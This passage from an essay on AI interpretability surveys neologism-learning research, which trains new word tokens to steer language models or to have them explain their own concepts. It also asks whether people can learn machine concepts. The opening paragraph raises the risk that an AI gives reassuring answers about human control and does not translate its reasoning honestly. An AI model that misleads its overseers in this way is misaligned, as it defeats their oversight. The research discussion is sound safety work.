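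This seems right, but it depends heavily on the follow-up questions. "Are we in control?" gets a reassuring answer today, and only a question about later consequences exposes the problem. Those consequences must also become expressible in human terms while people can still act on them. Christiano assumed that people could otherwise keep up with the AI and that it would translate its reasoning honestly, though training it to do so is an unsolved problem. He said he was certainly not confident in the conclusion.

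### Could people learn the machine's concepts instead?

When existing words fit badly, people can coin new ones, as they did with *feicui*. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Been Kim, 2025) proposes doing this systematically, both for human concepts that machines lack and for machine concepts that people lack. A good word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. "Thing" is too broad, and a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too narrow. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's category is the same as their own. Researchers found a "sentiment neuron" that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but its category probably differs from the human one in ways that are easy to miss because the label is familiar.

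One objection is that existing words are enough, since we can always describe a new concept at length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible, but ask us to imagine talking about buildings without the word "house". A short word is also easy to combine with others, as in "houseboat".

Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's numbers until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of answer. To capture a concept of the model's own, they had Google's Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between high and low scores. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when it was asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for "extremely not" good ones. The latter included refusals, which suggests that Gemma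 rated refusing to answer very low.

Later experiments found that such words control models well. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery or single-sentence answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The researchers also trained words for more complex concepts, including one about payments. The word for that concept got the maximum score for bringing the subject into the model's answers. But writing about payments is much easier than recognizing them, and the experiment didn't test whether the model could tell a payment from coins that someone was only holding.

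The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. Replacing a new word with a long description compiled from the model's replies closed 83% of the gap, while replacing it with the first one-word synonym the model offered closed only 25%. Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. For the word that meant single-sentence answers, the model offered "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened the answers of a different Google model. So a machine can explain its concept with an English word that works for machines but misleads people. If it used "settled" in a private sense like this, Ben could misunderstand an answer that seemed clear.

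New words don't always beat plain instructions. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another small model:

| Method | Short answers: gap closed | Answers for children: gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| One new word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

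When they asked the model to explain the second word, it sometimes invented other words, such as "poornessily". These concepts were easy to describe in English, so a new word added little. A concept with no ordinary name is a fairer test. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried one, "answers that a stronger model would find more probable". The model gave such answers 28% of the time when shown five examples, and 67% of the time with a new word.

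Teaching a language model a new sense of an old word may be harder than teaching it a new word. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of language models on new Korean words, found that a model's earlier reading of a familiar word is hard to override, even with a correct definition. This is a reason to give tokens that don't discharge debts their own name rather than teach the machine a revised sense of "payment".

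All these experiments measured what a word does to a machine, not whether people can learn the machine's concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing that by having people predict whether the concept applies to new examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a higher standard, that learning the concept lets people solve problems they couldn't solve before.

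The results so far are mixed. In the best-known success, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who had each won a world title and were unusually well prepared to learn them. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), groups that included machine players in the first generation earned more than all-human groups and kept a smaller advantage four generations later. Those participants passed on a way of doing a task, which needn't involve a concept they could put into words. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned a strategy by themselves with people who also had explanations from a language model or an expert. It found that the language model's explanations weren't yet enough to teach the strategy, and that automatic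 ratings of their quality poorly predicted what people learned.

Even good teaching would have to be selective. If people needed a new word for every realizer of payment, they would have to learn the same open-ended list that the machine started with. A new word is worth learning when it covers realizers that share a consequence people care about, such as "payments that the buyer can take back".
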